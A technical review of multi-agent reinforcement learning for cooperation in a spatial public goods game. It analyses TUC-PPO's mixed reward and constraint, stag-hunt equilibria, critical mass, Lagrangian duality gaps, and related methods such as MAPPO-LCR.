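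Yang and colleagues also report that the learning rate, the discount factor γ and the weight on the critic's loss had negligible effects within standard ranges. γ should matter to an agent that cooperates now to win its neighbours' cooperation later, because it sets how much future reward counts. If cooperation survived at a γ close to 0, such reciprocity could not be the cause. However, the paper does not give the range tested, and standard values of γ are all fairly close to 1.

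### Missing tests

The comparison between TUC-PPO and plain PPO changes two things at once, since TUC-PPO has both a mixed reward and a constraint. Yang and colleagues credit the constraint with the improvement, but their experiments cannot separate the two. They did not run:

- the mixed reward without the constraint;
- the constraint without the mixed reward, so that agents learn from their own payoff plus the penalty;
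- a fixed team weight w in place of the adaptive one;
- any threshold τ other than 0.5, or any step size for the multiplier other than 0.01;
- any game other than the spatial public goods game, or any lattice of a different size or shape;
- repeated runs for each starting layout;
- a population that had already learned to defect;
- a cooperative population into which they introduced new defectors, although they claim that TUC-PPO resists invasion.

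The group's later papers do not fill these gaps. *MAPPO-LCR* repeats the plain PPO runs but not the TUC-PPO runs, and *GRPO-GCC* uses plain GRPO, Q-learning and Fermi imitation as its baselines.

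## Why can full cooperation become an equilibrium?

With plain payoffs and r below 5, universal defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Under TUC-PPO's mixed reward, the amount an agent loses by cooperating depends on its neighbours. An agent surrounded by defectors still does better by defecting, but one surrounded by cooperators can do better by cooperating, even when r is well below 5. Universal cooperation then becomes a second equilibrium, and the starting point determines which one the population reaches.

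### The cooperation margin under the mixed reward

Yang and colleagues do not calculate the cooperation margin, but it follows from their formulas. If an agent switches from defecting to cooperating while the others' actions stay fixed, its individual reward changes by r − 5 and its team utility changes from 0 to (r/5)(n + 1) − 1. The mixed reward gives these changes weights of 1 − w and w, so the margin is

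(1 − w)(r − 5) + w[(r/5)(n + 1) − 1].

Each additional cooperating neighbour adds wr/5. This calculation treats w as fixed and leaves out the constraint penalty, which is not part of any agent's reward. Treating w as fixed is nearly exact if w depends on the whole population's rewards, because one agent among 40,000 barely changes w.

At w = 0.5, the margin is zero when r = 30/(6 + n).

| Cooperating neighbours (n) | Value of r at which the margin is zero | Margin at r = 3.5 |
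|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | −0.90 |
| 1 | 4.29 | −0.55 |
| 2 | 3.75 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 3.33 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 3.00 | +0.50 |

When no neighbours cooperate, the margin is zero at r = 5 for every w. A lone cooperator's team utility is r/5 − 1, which is one fifth of r − 5, so both parts of the margin are negative when r < 5. Universal defection therefore remains an equilibrium for r < 5, however heavily the reward favours the team.

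With four cooperating neighbours, the margin simplifies to r − 5 + 4w, so universal cooperation is an equilibrium of a single round when r exceeds 5 − 4w, which is 3.0 when w = 0.5. In a population that has always cooperated, the weight formula gives w ≈ 0.55, which lowers the boundary to about 2.8.

The boundary is also evidence that σ in the weight formula is a sigmoid. With a ReLU, w would be 0.2 in a fully cooperative population, and universal cooperation would be an equilibrium only above r = 4.2. But all 50 runs at r = 3.7 ended in full cooperation.

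### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) traces the story to Rousseau. A hunter gets the highest reward from hunting the stag together and the lowest from hunting it alone, so each does best by matching the other. The game has a good equilibrium, in which both hunt the stag, and a bad one, in which both hunt hares.

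TUC-PPO's mixed reward creates a game of this type. At r = 3.5 and w = 0.5, an agent's reward is:

- 7.5 if everyone cooperates;
- 7 if it defects and everyone else cooperates;
- 0 if everyone defects;
- −0.9 if it cooperates and everyone else defects.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the first two would be reversed, as they still are in the agents' actual payoffs. The mixed reward changes the game the agents learn from but not the underlying social dilemma, so an agent that went back to learning from its own payoff would again gain by defecting.

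Helbing and Lozano (2009), in *On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, classify how changes to payoffs can produce cooperation. Some changes make cooperation the only stable outcome, as raising r above 5 does on the lattice. Others turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where cooperation and defection are both stable. In their analysis, repeated interaction between the same players has this second effect. TUC-PPO's mixed reward has the same effect.

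A bonus for cooperators does not always produce a stag hunt. In *The Shared Reward Dilemma* (2007), the cooperators split a fixed prize. With two players, this produces a stag hunt only if half the prize makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a cooperator, but the whole prize does not make it worthwhile to cooperate alone. In Altmann and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns one point more whether or not the other player cooperates, so the prize would have to be both more than 2 and less than 1, which is impossible. TUC-PPO avoids this problem because its bonus grows with the number of cooperating neighbours.

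Cooperators and defectors can also coexist in equilibrium on the lattice. In the half-and-half layout, a cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours, and a defector on the border has one. At w = 0.5, neither gains by switching if r is between 3.33 and 4.29. Agents that responded to their neighbours could therefore keep this layout indefinitely, but the untrained network breaks it up at the first step.

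### Critical mass and basins of attraction

Suppose every agent cooperates with the same probability x, independently of the others. It then has 4x cooperating neighbours on average. Because the margin rises by the same amount with each cooperating neighbour, the average margin is the margin at n = 4x. For w = 0.5, it is zero at

x = 7.5/r − 1.5.

Above this value of x, cooperating earns more than defecting, so learning raises x, which increases the advantage of cooperating further. Below it, learning lowers x and cooperating becomes even less worthwhile. The value is therefore a critical mass, separating the basin of attraction of universal cooperation above it from that of universal defection below it.

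The critical mass is 38% at r = 4, 50% at r = 3.75, 71% at r = 3.4 and 84% at r = 3.2. At r = 3.0 it reaches 100%, and the basin of cooperation disappears.

*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) proves a general version of this result for groups drawn at random from a large population. If the gain from cooperating changes sign once, from negative to positive, as the number of other cooperators rises, then full cooperation and full defection are both stable, and exactly one unstable point lies between them. The ordinary linear public goods game has no such point because the gain from cooperating is constant. The theorem also covers a population in which everyone uses the same adjustable probability of cooperating. Lattice agents that share a network are in a similar situation, although their neighbours are fixed and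 their probabilities can depend on what they observe.

The instability of the critical point explains why TUC-PPO runs ended at either 0% or 100% cooperation. At r = 3.5 and w = 0.5, the critical mass is 64%. A population with 66% cooperators has a margin of 0.02, which grows to 0.36 by the time it reaches 90%. A population that starts at 62% has a slightly negative margin and moves toward 0%. Two runs with the same settings can therefore end in opposite states if their untrained networks start on opposite sides of the critical mass.

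*On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) supports this picture with a proof that policy-gradient learning converges with high probability to a stable equilibrium if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. When there are several equilibria, the guarantee applies only within the basin of each, and noise in the gradient estimates always has some chance of pushing learning out of a basin. On the lattice, this noise should matter less than usual because each update averages over 40,000 agents. The theorem covers agents that store a separate probability for every action in every state, and the paper leaves neural networks to future work.

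Critical mass also explains why the population still defects at r = 3.0, although universal cooperation can be an equilibrium there. Even at the highest weight, w = 0.55, the critical mass at this r is 85%. If half the agents cooperate at first, the formula gives a weight of only 0.52, and the critical mass rises to about 94%. An untrained network that cooperates about half the time starts far below both thresholds, whatever the starting layout.

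### Does this account fit the experiments?

The account correctly predicts that each run ends in a uniform state and that cooperation becomes more likely as r rises. But it overestimates the value of r at which the switch to cooperation occurs.

If an untrained network cooperates half the time, an agent has two cooperating neighbours on average. At w = 0.5, the margin is zero at r = 3.75. The formula gives a weight of 0.52 for such a population, which lowers this value to 3.68. The switch should therefore occur near r = 3.7, and runs below that should usually end in defection. But the observed midpoint is near 3.4, and most runs at r = 3.5 already ended in cooperation.

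A different weight cannot explain the gap. With w at its maximum of 0.55, the predicted switch is still at r = 3.59. Lowering it to 3.4 would require a weight of about 0.61, which the sigmoid formula cannot produce from rewards summed over the whole population.

Three features of the learning process could explain the gap, but Yang and colleagues did not test any of them conclusively.

The policy can respond to n, whereas the calculation assumes that everyone cooperates with the same probability. If agents tend to repeat their last action, an agent that has just seen three or four neighbours cooperate can expect many of them to do so again. Training would then favour cooperation in those places even while the average margin is negative, and clusters of cooperators might grow. But responding to n could also reduce cooperation. At r = 3.4 and w = 0.5, an agent does better by cooperating only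 if at least three of its neighbours cooperate. When a random half of the population cooperates, only 31% of agents have that many cooperating neighbours, so cooperation would fall if all agents immediately started cooperating only under that condition.

Untrained networks also differ in how often they cooperate. This variation can explain why the switch happens over a range of r, but probably not why its midpoint is so low. Random weights are equally likely to favour either action, so about half the networks should start with a majority of defectors. For half the runs to succeed near r = 3.4, about half the networks would have to start with roughly 65% to 70% cooperation. Yang and colleagues could check this by comparing each run's cooperation rate after the first step with its final outcome.

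Future rewards could make cooperating more valuable if neighbours respond by cooperating more. At r = 3.4, w = 0.5 and 50% cooperation, an agent loses 0.28 per round by cooperating. Suppose each additional cooperating neighbour makes an agent 8 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round. Cooperating now would then make all four neighbours more likely to cooperate, and their extra contributions in the next round would roughly cover the loss.

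Plain PPO's failure at r = 4.9 counts against this explanation, because cooperating would have raised an agent's own payoff there if it had made each neighbour just over 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate. The explanation could still hold, though, because only the mixed reward gives agents a reason to cooperate more when their neighbours do.

The constraint is another possible cause, if its penalty affects the policy at all.

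### How do learners choose between equilibria in other stag hunts?

Experiments on simpler stag hunts show how much the rewards for failed coordination matter. Tang and colleagues gave two players 4 points each if they hunted the stag together and 1 each if both took hares. A player who took a hare while the other hunted the stag got 3. They set the payoff for hunting the stag alone at −5, −20, −50 or −100 and trained PPO agents ten times at each setting. The agents rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as the payoff for hunting alone fell. They also proved that, from random starting policies, policy gradients reach the stag equilibrium at most 27% of the time at −5 and at most 2% of the time at −100. Each equilibrium has the same payoffs in all four games, so only the size of the basins changes.

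The learning rule also affects which equilibrium players reach. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two rules in a stag hunt with two stages. Log-linear learning, in which players usually choose the best response but sometimes make mistakes, settles on the safe equilibrium as the mistakes become rare. A rule designed to favour outcomes that are better for everyone settles on the equilibrium in which players hunt the stag.

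Modifying the policy-gradient update can also change the basins without changing the rewards. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina et al., 2026) adds a correction that accounts for how an agent's policy affects what the other agent learns. On a grid of 441 starting policies, ordinary policy gradients reached cooperation from 27.0% of them, and the corrected method from 42.6%. The additional successes lay mostly along the boundary between the basins. The benefit was fragile with neural networks. In a cooking game, one run out of 25 accounted for most of the increase in average score.

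*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) changes the rewards instead, as TUC-PPO does. Each agent learns from (1 − w) times its own reward plus w times its partner's reward, so the partner's reward serves as the team utility. The paper compares selfish agents (w = 0) with prosocial agents (w = 0.5).

Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem concerns agents that hold a belief about how likely their partner is to hunt. Each agent chooses the better action given its belief, then updates it after seeing what the partner did. Both agents hunt if their beliefs start above a critical value, and seeing each other hunt makes them more confident, but they end up with the safe option if both beliefs start below it. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that an agent's critical value falls as its w rises, so the basin of the hunting equilibrium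 grows even if only one agent is prosocial.

In their main experiment, hunting together paid 2 and the safe option, foraging, always paid 1. If hunting alone costs k points, their formula gives a critical belief of

(1 − w)(1 + k)/(2 + k).

At k = 4, a selfish agent hunts only if it thinks its partner is at least 83% likely to hunt. For a prosocial agent with w = 0.5, this threshold is 42%, and it stays below 50% however large k becomes, because the agent also counts the loss its partner suffers by hunting alone. TUC-PPO's team utility does not include others' losses. At the same weight, the critical mass on the lattice is below 50% only when r exceeds 3.75.

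Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained pairs of policy-gradient agents and varied the payoff for hunting alone. When this payoff was low, selfish pairs often failed to reach the good equilibrium. Prosocial rewards made reaching it more likely without guaranteeing it, and one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. Once one agent learns to hunt, hunting also becomes worthwhile for its selfish partner.

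The effect was less dependable in larger groups. In groups of five, each agent chose one action and played the stag hunt with everyone it was connected to. When four agents were connected only to the fifth, making that fifth agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. A single prosocial agent had little influence when all five were connected to one another.

Prosocial rewards helped even less in a game where the least active player sets the result. Each of five players chose an effort from 0 to 5, and everyone received a multiple of the lowest effort minus their own effort. Even with five prosocial agents and a high multiple, groups coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium. Everyone already receives the same benefit, so adding the group's average reward with equal weight only reduces the apparent penalty per unit of effort from 1 to 0.6, without making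 a high effort more likely to raise the lowest effort. If the others choose at random, raising one's effort from 4 to 5 raises the lowest effort in only one of every 1,296 rounds on average. Cooperation is easier on the lattice because each cooperating neighbour adds to team utility, whatever the other neighbours do.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested three games on a 5 by 5 grid and a version of the video game Pong, using neural networks that learned from images. Prosocial rewards generally helped there too, but how much they helped depended on what agents came across while exploring. In a harvesting game, a young plant gave 1 point to the agent that picked it, while a mature plant gave 2 points to both agents. Random movement often led agents to mature plants, and making one agent prosocial was enough to help.

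In the grid version of the stag hunt, the stag chased the nearest agent. Early in training, that agent usually met the stag alone and learned to avoid it, so a single prosocial agent made little difference. Success in these games therefore depended on the rewards untrained agents received for their clumsy behaviour, as well as on the rewards at the two equilibria.

All these games already had a good equilibrium with selfish agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that in a social dilemma, a selfish partner may exploit a lone prosocial agent. TUC-PPO avoids this during training by giving all 40,000 agents the same mixed reward, which creates both the good equilibrium and its basin of attraction.

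## Is it the constraint or the mixed reward that changes the outcome?

The mixed reward almost certainly explains why TUC-PPO cooperates at lower values of r than plain PPO. In the printed equations, the constraint penalty has no influence on the policy. Most runs that ended in cooperation probably also met the team utility requirement from the start, so there was no violation to correct. A standard constraint would act through the agents' rewards, and its effect on the lattice would depend heavily on how fast the multiplier changed.

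### How constrained learning normally works

The standard multiplier method alternates between improving the policy with η held fixed and adjusting η. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO needs only relatively small code changes to use it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) set out to improve the method in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

For a requirement that average team utility reach τ, both steps work on the same quantity, called the Lagrangian:

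average individual reward + η × (average team utility − τ).

The policy step tries to raise it. The multiplier step tries to lower it, which gives the textbook rule for updating η. Since ητ is the same for every policy, the policy step is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

individual reward + η × team utility.

In *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) call this a surrogate reward and use it for teams that must meet several thresholds at once.

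The multiplier is therefore a team weight that adjusts itself. Dividing the surrogate reward by 1 + η leaves the best policy unchanged and gives

(1 − u) × individual reward + u × team utility, with u = η / (1 + η).

This is TUC-PPO's mixed reward with u in place of w. A multiplier of 1 gives a team weight of 0.5, and a multiplier of 4 gives 0.8. Stooke and colleagues rescale the objective this way to stop a large multiplier from causing huge policy updates. A standard constraint would raise the team weight when the team did badly, but TUC-PPO's weight stays near one half and falls slightly.

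The critic also has to account for the multiplier. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* shows that the penalty changes the value function the critic is supposed to learn. Stooke and colleagues train one critic for reward and another for cost, because a single critic would have to relearn its predictions every time the multiplier changed. TUC-PPO's only critic predicts the mixed reward, without the penalty.

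### Why the printed penalty cannot change the policy

Yang and colleagues begin with the correct Lagrangian, which contains the policy's expected team utility. This expectation depends on the network's parameters θ, which affect how likely the agents are to cooperate. They then replace the expectation with the average team utility in the batch. The batch average is a good measure of team utility, but it no longer depends on θ, because the agents have already acted and a small change to the network cannot alter what they did.

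If the batch average is 0.3 and the multiplier is 1, the penalty adds 0.2 to the loss. It would add the same 0.2 for any nearby value of θ, so its gradient is zero and it doesn't change the network's update.

Ordinary rewards are also fixed numbers by the time of the update, but they affect the policy because PPO multiplies each agent's advantage estimate by a probability ratio that depends on θ. A working penalty would also need to be multiplied by this ratio, which would happen if η times team utility were added to each agent's reward. As printed, the penalty enters neither the advantage estimates nor the returns that the critic learns to predict.

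The printed update rule for η would be a problem even if the penalty did reach the policy, because it makes every later value of η depend on the unstated starting value. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists it as an advantage of MAPPO-Lagrangian, a multi-agent form of PPO with constraints, that the starting values of its multipliers matter less because the multipliers adapt.

All this concerns the algorithm as printed. Yang and colleagues have released code, and it may handle the penalty differently.

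### What the runs suggest

If an untrained network cooperates half the time, average team utility starts at 0.3r − 0.5. This starting value is 0.52 at r = 3.4 and 0.61 at r = 3.7, so a typical run at these settings meets the threshold of 0.5 before any training. If cooperation rises from there, both the shortfall and the printed penalty stay at zero.

The starting average reaches 0.5 at r = 3.33, close to where the experiments switch from defection to cooperation. A working constraint would not explain this match, because it would push agents toward cooperation below 3.33, where most runs defected, and would have little effect above it.

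The constraint also cannot explain why cooperation lasts. At r = 3.5, most runs ended at full cooperation, where average team utility is five times the threshold and the penalty, as printed, is zero. Only the mixed reward can keep the agents cooperating at that point. By the earlier formula, it makes the reward for cooperating 0.7 higher than the reward for defecting.

The constraint failed in the runs at r = 3.0. All the agents defected within about 100 iterations and average team utility ended at 0, even though full cooperation would have met the requirement with an average team utility of 2. This result is consistent with the penalty having no gradient, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a working constraint could also have failed here.

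The constraint may still have some effect, because the mixed reward alone predicts a switch near r = 3.7 and the observed switch is near 3.4. If the code added η times team utility to the mixed reward, an η of about 0.2 would move the predicted switch to about 3.4. The printed update rule would barely change an η of that size in the first 40 iterations, so the multiplier would act as a small, nearly constant increase in the team weight.

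### What a working constraint would do on the lattice

Suppose each agent learns from its own payoff plus η times its team utility. Its cooperation margin is then

r − 5 + η[(r/5)(n + 1) − 1].

As η grows, the bracketed term determines whether an agent gains by cooperating. It is positive whenever (r/5)(n + 1) exceeds 1, so one cooperating neighbour is enough when r is above 2.5. The required multiplier η can be large. At r = 3.0, an agent with four cooperating neighbours gains by cooperating once η exceeds 1, but an agent with only one needs η above 10.

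The next table gives the critical mass for several multipliers, again assuming that all agents cooperate with the same probability.

| Multiplier η | Equivalent team weight | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 | r = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | none | 100% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.67 | none | 58% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 75% | 33% | 21% |
| without limit | 1.00 | 38% | 17% | 11% |

A strong multiplier could therefore produce cooperation at values of r where every TUC-PPO run defected. But the critical mass never reaches zero below r = 5. With no cooperating neighbours, the margin is (r − 5)(1 + η/5), which is negative and falls further as η rises. At r = 3.0, a lone cooperator loses 2 when η = 0 and 4 when η = 5. Once everyone defects, the requirement remains unmet, η keeps rising, and a lone cooperator would lose even more. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) notes that Lagrangian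 penalties grow without bound while agents violate a constraint. On a lattice of defectors, this growth would discourage cooperation.

Counting an agent's effect on its neighbours does not remove this trap. When an agent cooperates, the team utility of each of its n cooperating neighbours rises by r/5, so the total changes by (r/5)(2n + 1) − 1. Counting this effect makes cooperation easier to sustain when n is at least 1, but a lone cooperator still lowers the total. The trap comes from how TUC-PPO defines team utility, because the agents' summed payoff rises with every contribution whenever r exceeds 1.

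The multiplier η would have to grow large enough to reverse the decline in cooperation before cooperation disappeared. At r = 3.0 with half the agents cooperating, that means exceeding 2.5. With TUC-PPO's step size of 0.01, the textbook rule raises η by at most about 0.005 per iteration, so it would need at least 500 iterations starting from zero. Plain PPO reached full defection within 100 iterations, even at r = 3.3.

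Starting at η = 3 would avoid this delay, but cooperation would not last. The population would move to full cooperation, and average team utility would rise to 2, well above the threshold. The multiplier would then fall by 0.015 per iteration and drop below 1 after about 130 iterations, at which point defecting would again give agents a higher reward than cooperating. When cooperation had declined to 55%, the constraint would be violated again. The population would then need η ≈ 2.2 to recover, but the multiplier would be below 1 and rising far too slowly.

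TUC-PPO's mixed reward could prevent this second collapse because it makes full cooperation an equilibrium at r = 3.0, even when η = 0. A working constraint could lift the population above the critical mass, and the mixed reward could then keep it there.

### The equilibrium that a constraint favours

A constraint on selfish agents does not normally lead to full cooperation, even if it works perfectly. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which agents have their own rewards but share a constraint. It defines an equilibrium as a set of policies where no agent can gain by a change that still satisfies the constraint. At full cooperation on the lattice, one agent can defect without bringing the average near 0.5. Full cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium of this kind when agents care only about their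 own payoffs.

A potential game has a single function that changes by exactly as much as an agent's reward whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Alatur and colleagues proved that maximizing this function within the constraint gives an equilibrium. For a single round of the lattice game, the function is (r − 5) times the number of cooperators, because each switch to cooperation changes the agent's own payoff by r − 5. When r is below 5, maximizing the function means having as few cooperators as the constraint allows. At r = 3.5, that is a compact block covering just over a fifth of the lattice, with everyone else defecting, whereas TUC-PPO's successful runs ended at 100% cooperation.

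Li and Azizan (2024) argue in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* that limits on accumulated cost do not ensure safety at every moment. Similarly, a constraint on the average over the lattice does not ensure that every part of the lattice meets it, as the compact block of cooperators shows.

### Oscillating multipliers

Constrained learning often overshoots even with a single agent. The standard multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising until the agent complies, by which time it may be much too high. Stooke and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach targets while avoiding hazards, and the constrained quantity oscillated or overshot its limit in most of the environments. Faster multiplier updates reduced the oscillations, but very fast ones made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the robots' rewards.

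Their remedy adds two terms to the multiplier. One is proportional to the current violation, so it acts immediately and disappears when the violation does. The other responds to how fast the cost is rising. In their tests, the proportional term damped most of the oscillations and kept rewards high over a wide range of settings.

A robot that breaks its limit for a while can still learn to comply later, but the lattice population may not recover, because one swing into full defection is permanent below r = 5. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs for the standard method rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy. On the lattice, a slow multiplier is the most likely to take effect too late to prevent full defection.

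A term proportional to the current shortfall could help. Suppose η is always 20 times the shortfall, agents otherwise learn from their own payoffs, and r = 3.0. If all agents cooperate with the same probability, cooperation that starts at 50% would settle at about 48%, because any further decline would raise η enough to reverse it. No TUC-PPO run ended in such a state, which is a further sign that the runs had no responsive constraint.

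### Why one multiplier may not be enough

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a single agent that can use a sufficiently general class of policies, the multiplier method with the right multiplier gives the same optimal value as solving the constrained problem directly. Alatur and colleagues showed with a small example that this property, called strong duality, can fail when agents randomize independently.

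In one game, two agents each choose 1 or 2. Both receive 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 if they differ. Choosing 2 together also incurs a cost of 1, and the average cost must not exceed 1/2. If the multiplier on the cost is below 1, the agents do best by always choosing 2 together, which breaks the limit. If it is above 1, they do best by always choosing 1 together, which earns 3. At exactly 1 the two options tie, and the method may return either the one that meets the limit or the one that breaks it.

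The agents can do better than 3 within the limit. If each independently chooses 2 about 71% of the time, they choose it together half the time and earn 3.09 on average. If they could flip a shared coin to decide between the two joint choices, they would earn 3.5. A single agent controlling both choices could do this, but independent agents cannot. The duality gap is the difference between 3.5 and 3.09.

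The lattice has a similar difficulty. When all agents cooperate with the same probability, every fixed η leads the population to either full cooperation or full defection, and the cooperation rate that just meets the threshold is unstable. A slowly changing multiplier can therefore push the population past the threshold in either direction without settling at it.

Chen and colleagues proved that the duality gap can occur even when all agents want to maximize the same reward. It appears exactly when every optimal joint policy needs coordination that independent choices cannot produce. Their bound on the standard algorithm's constraint violation has one term that shrinks with more training and another, proportional to the gap, that does not. They also constructed a problem in which the multiplier method always produces policies that break the constraints, while a method without multipliers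 converges to the best policy. In another problem they constructed, the multiplier method does better.

Some cooperative problems do have strong duality. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves it for teams whose members see only part of their environment. The proof uses a theorem that requires the set of policies to be convex, meaning that any blend of two policies is also in the set. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure of strong duality in their setting to a lack of convexity. Blending two sets of independent policies, as by flipping a shared coin to choose between them, generally produces behaviour that independent agents cannot reproduce.

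A changing multiplier can sometimes replace the coin. In *The Lagrangian Method For Solving Constrained Markov Games*, agents solve the game for the current multiplier, update the multiplier from the resulting costs, and solve the game again. The sequence of solutions forms an equilibrium policy that varies over time. In the two-agent example, alternating between the joint choices each round would meet the limit on average and earn 3.5. Gradient learners on the lattice could not alternate like this because they would get stuck in full defection.

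### Methods with stronger guarantees

In the main algorithm of *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021), agents take turns making small updates and accept only those that keep their estimated costs within the limits, rather than relying on a multiplier alone. The paper proves that in the idealized version, the team's reward never falls and every policy in the sequence satisfies the constraints. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) cautions that the practical version, which uses neural networks, may still break a constraint in individual episodes because of sampling error and approximations.

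The proof would not carry over to TUC-PPO. It assumes that all agents share one reward and that each cost depends only on the state and one agent's own action. Lattice agents have separate payoffs, and their team utility depends on what their neighbours do in the same round. The guarantee also covers the first policy in the sequence, so training has to start from a policy that already meets the requirement. An untrained network on the lattice typically meets it only above r = 3.33.

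For agents with separate rewards, Alatur and colleagues let one agent at a time improve its policy within the constraint and proved that this process reaches an approximate equilibrium. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) removes the need to take turns. Each agent sees only the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the common cost. The agents limit how far their policies move and switch between improving reward and reducing cost, rather than adjusting a multiplier. The proof covers constrained potential games under some technical conditions, and the simulations use a pollution tax model and an energy market. On the lattice, such a method could still converge to an equilibrium with widespread free-riding.

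TUC-PPO is not unusual in using a single multiplier for the whole population. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) also gives all agents the same multipliers because they share the same constraints. Yu, Zhang and colleagues show in *Teamwork Reinforcement Learning with Concave Utilities* that a central coordinator can pursue a team goal by adjusting each agent's reward. The agents solve separate local tasks, and the process converges to the best outcome for the team. In their setting, each agent controls its own part of the state space.

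### An experiment that would settle the question

The decisive test would switch the mixed reward and the constraint on and off separately. It should also include a constraint that acts through the reward, to check whether constraining team utility is itself unhelpful or was only implemented incorrectly. The predictions below follow from the printed equations and the margins calculated above.

| Reward | Constraint | Prediction |
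|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | none | defection below r = 5, as Yang and colleagues found for plain PPO |
| Own payoff | printed penalty | the same as plain PPO |
| Mixed reward | none | the same as TUC-PPO |
| Mixed reward | printed penalty | a switch near r = 3.4, as Yang and colleagues found for TUC-PPO |
| Own payoff | η × team utility in the reward, starting at η = 3 | at r = 3.0, cooperation at first and defection later |
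| Mixed reward | η × team utility in the reward, starting at η = 1 | at r = 3.0, lasting cooperation |

The last two rows use the textbook multiplier rule, which lets η fall as well as rise.

Comparing the third and fourth rows would need very few runs. If both versions start from the same network weights and use the same random numbers, a penalty without a gradient should leave every action unchanged, apart from tiny hardware rounding differences. If two such runs clearly diverged early, the code would not match the equations. In that case, 50 runs per version at each r from 3.0 to 3.7 would measure how much the constraint contributes. Recording η, w and average team utility at every iteration would also show when the constraint acts.

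## Do other collective reward terms move the threshold in the same way?

Three later methods from overlapping author groups also lower the value of r at which the lattice population starts to cooperate, but they change the game in different ways. GRPO-GCC (October 2025) multiplies the payoffs of cooperators, MAPPO-LCR (December 2025) rewards every agent for the cooperators in its group, and LMFPPO-UBP (February 2026) fines defectors. Only the fine produces the same kind of game as TUC-PPO's mixed reward, a stag hunt in which universal defection and universal cooperation are both equilibria. MAPPO-LCR's added reward can make cooperation dominant. GRPO-GCC's bonus at best leaves a few agents defecting.

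The cooperation margin explains these differences. The margins below and the predictions based on them are calculated from the published reward formulas and do not appear in the papers.

### A payment for each cooperator in the group

MAPPO-LCR adds a local cooperation reward (LCR) to MAPPO, the version of PPO with a lattice-wide critic. Each agent receives its own payoff plus b/4 for every cooperator in the group of five centred on it, including itself if it cooperates. Yang and colleagues write b as ζ, which in TUC-PPO denotes the multiplier's step size.

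At b = 3, an agent with two cooperating neighbours receives 1.5 if it defects and 2.25 if it cooperates. With four cooperating neighbours it receives 3 or 3.75. Cooperating adds 0.75 in both cases, because the agent's own switch adds one cooperator to the count. The margin is therefore

r − 5 + b/4.

Within a single round, the margin for contributing under this rule does not depend on how many neighbours cooperate, because an agent collects the payment for its neighbours whatever it does. The rule amounts to a flat subsidy of b/4 for contributing. Under TUC-PPO, a defector receives no team utility however many of its neighbours cooperate, so the margin rises with each cooperating neighbour.

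At b = 3 the margin is zero at r = 4.25. Below that value defection is dominant. Above it cooperation is dominant, so the population needs no critical mass of cooperators. In 50 runs at each setting, Yang and colleagues found full defection in every run up to r = 4.3 and full cooperation in every run from r = 4.4. No setting gave mixed results, whereas with TUC-PPO some runs succeeded and others failed between r = 3.2 and r = 3.6. A dominant strategy should produce this consistency, because the result does not depend on how often the untrained network happens to cooperate.

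The prediction is slightly off at r = 4.3, where the margin is +0.05 and the agents should have cooperated but did not. Chance alone would have produced at least a few cooperative runs, so something systematic must have outweighed this small advantage. The code may divide the count by 5 instead of 4, which would make the margin zero at r = 4.4. However, plain PPO gives mixed results when its margin is zero, whereas all 50 MAPPO-LCR runs cooperated at r = 4.4.

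Agents also learned to cooperate faster when the margin was larger. At r = 4.4, where cooperating is worth 0.15, one run took up to 200 iterations to reach full cooperation. At r = 4.7, where it is worth 0.45, runs from all three starting layouts took fewer than 90. The agents stayed evenly mixed while they learned, so cooperation did not spread outwards from protected clusters.

Under MAPPO-LCR at r = 4.7, even a population that has learned to defect should eventually learn to cooperate, because a lone cooperator earns 0.45 more than it would by defecting. This could be very slow, since agents that almost never cooperate rarely discover this advantage. Under TUC-PPO, cooperating alone earns less than defecting for every r below 5.

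The payment is responsible for the lower threshold, since the critic alone left the switch at r = 5. The critic did make the results at r = 5 more uniform. The mean cooperation rate was 42.5% with a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points, whereas the interval for plain PPO implies a standard deviation of about 27 points.

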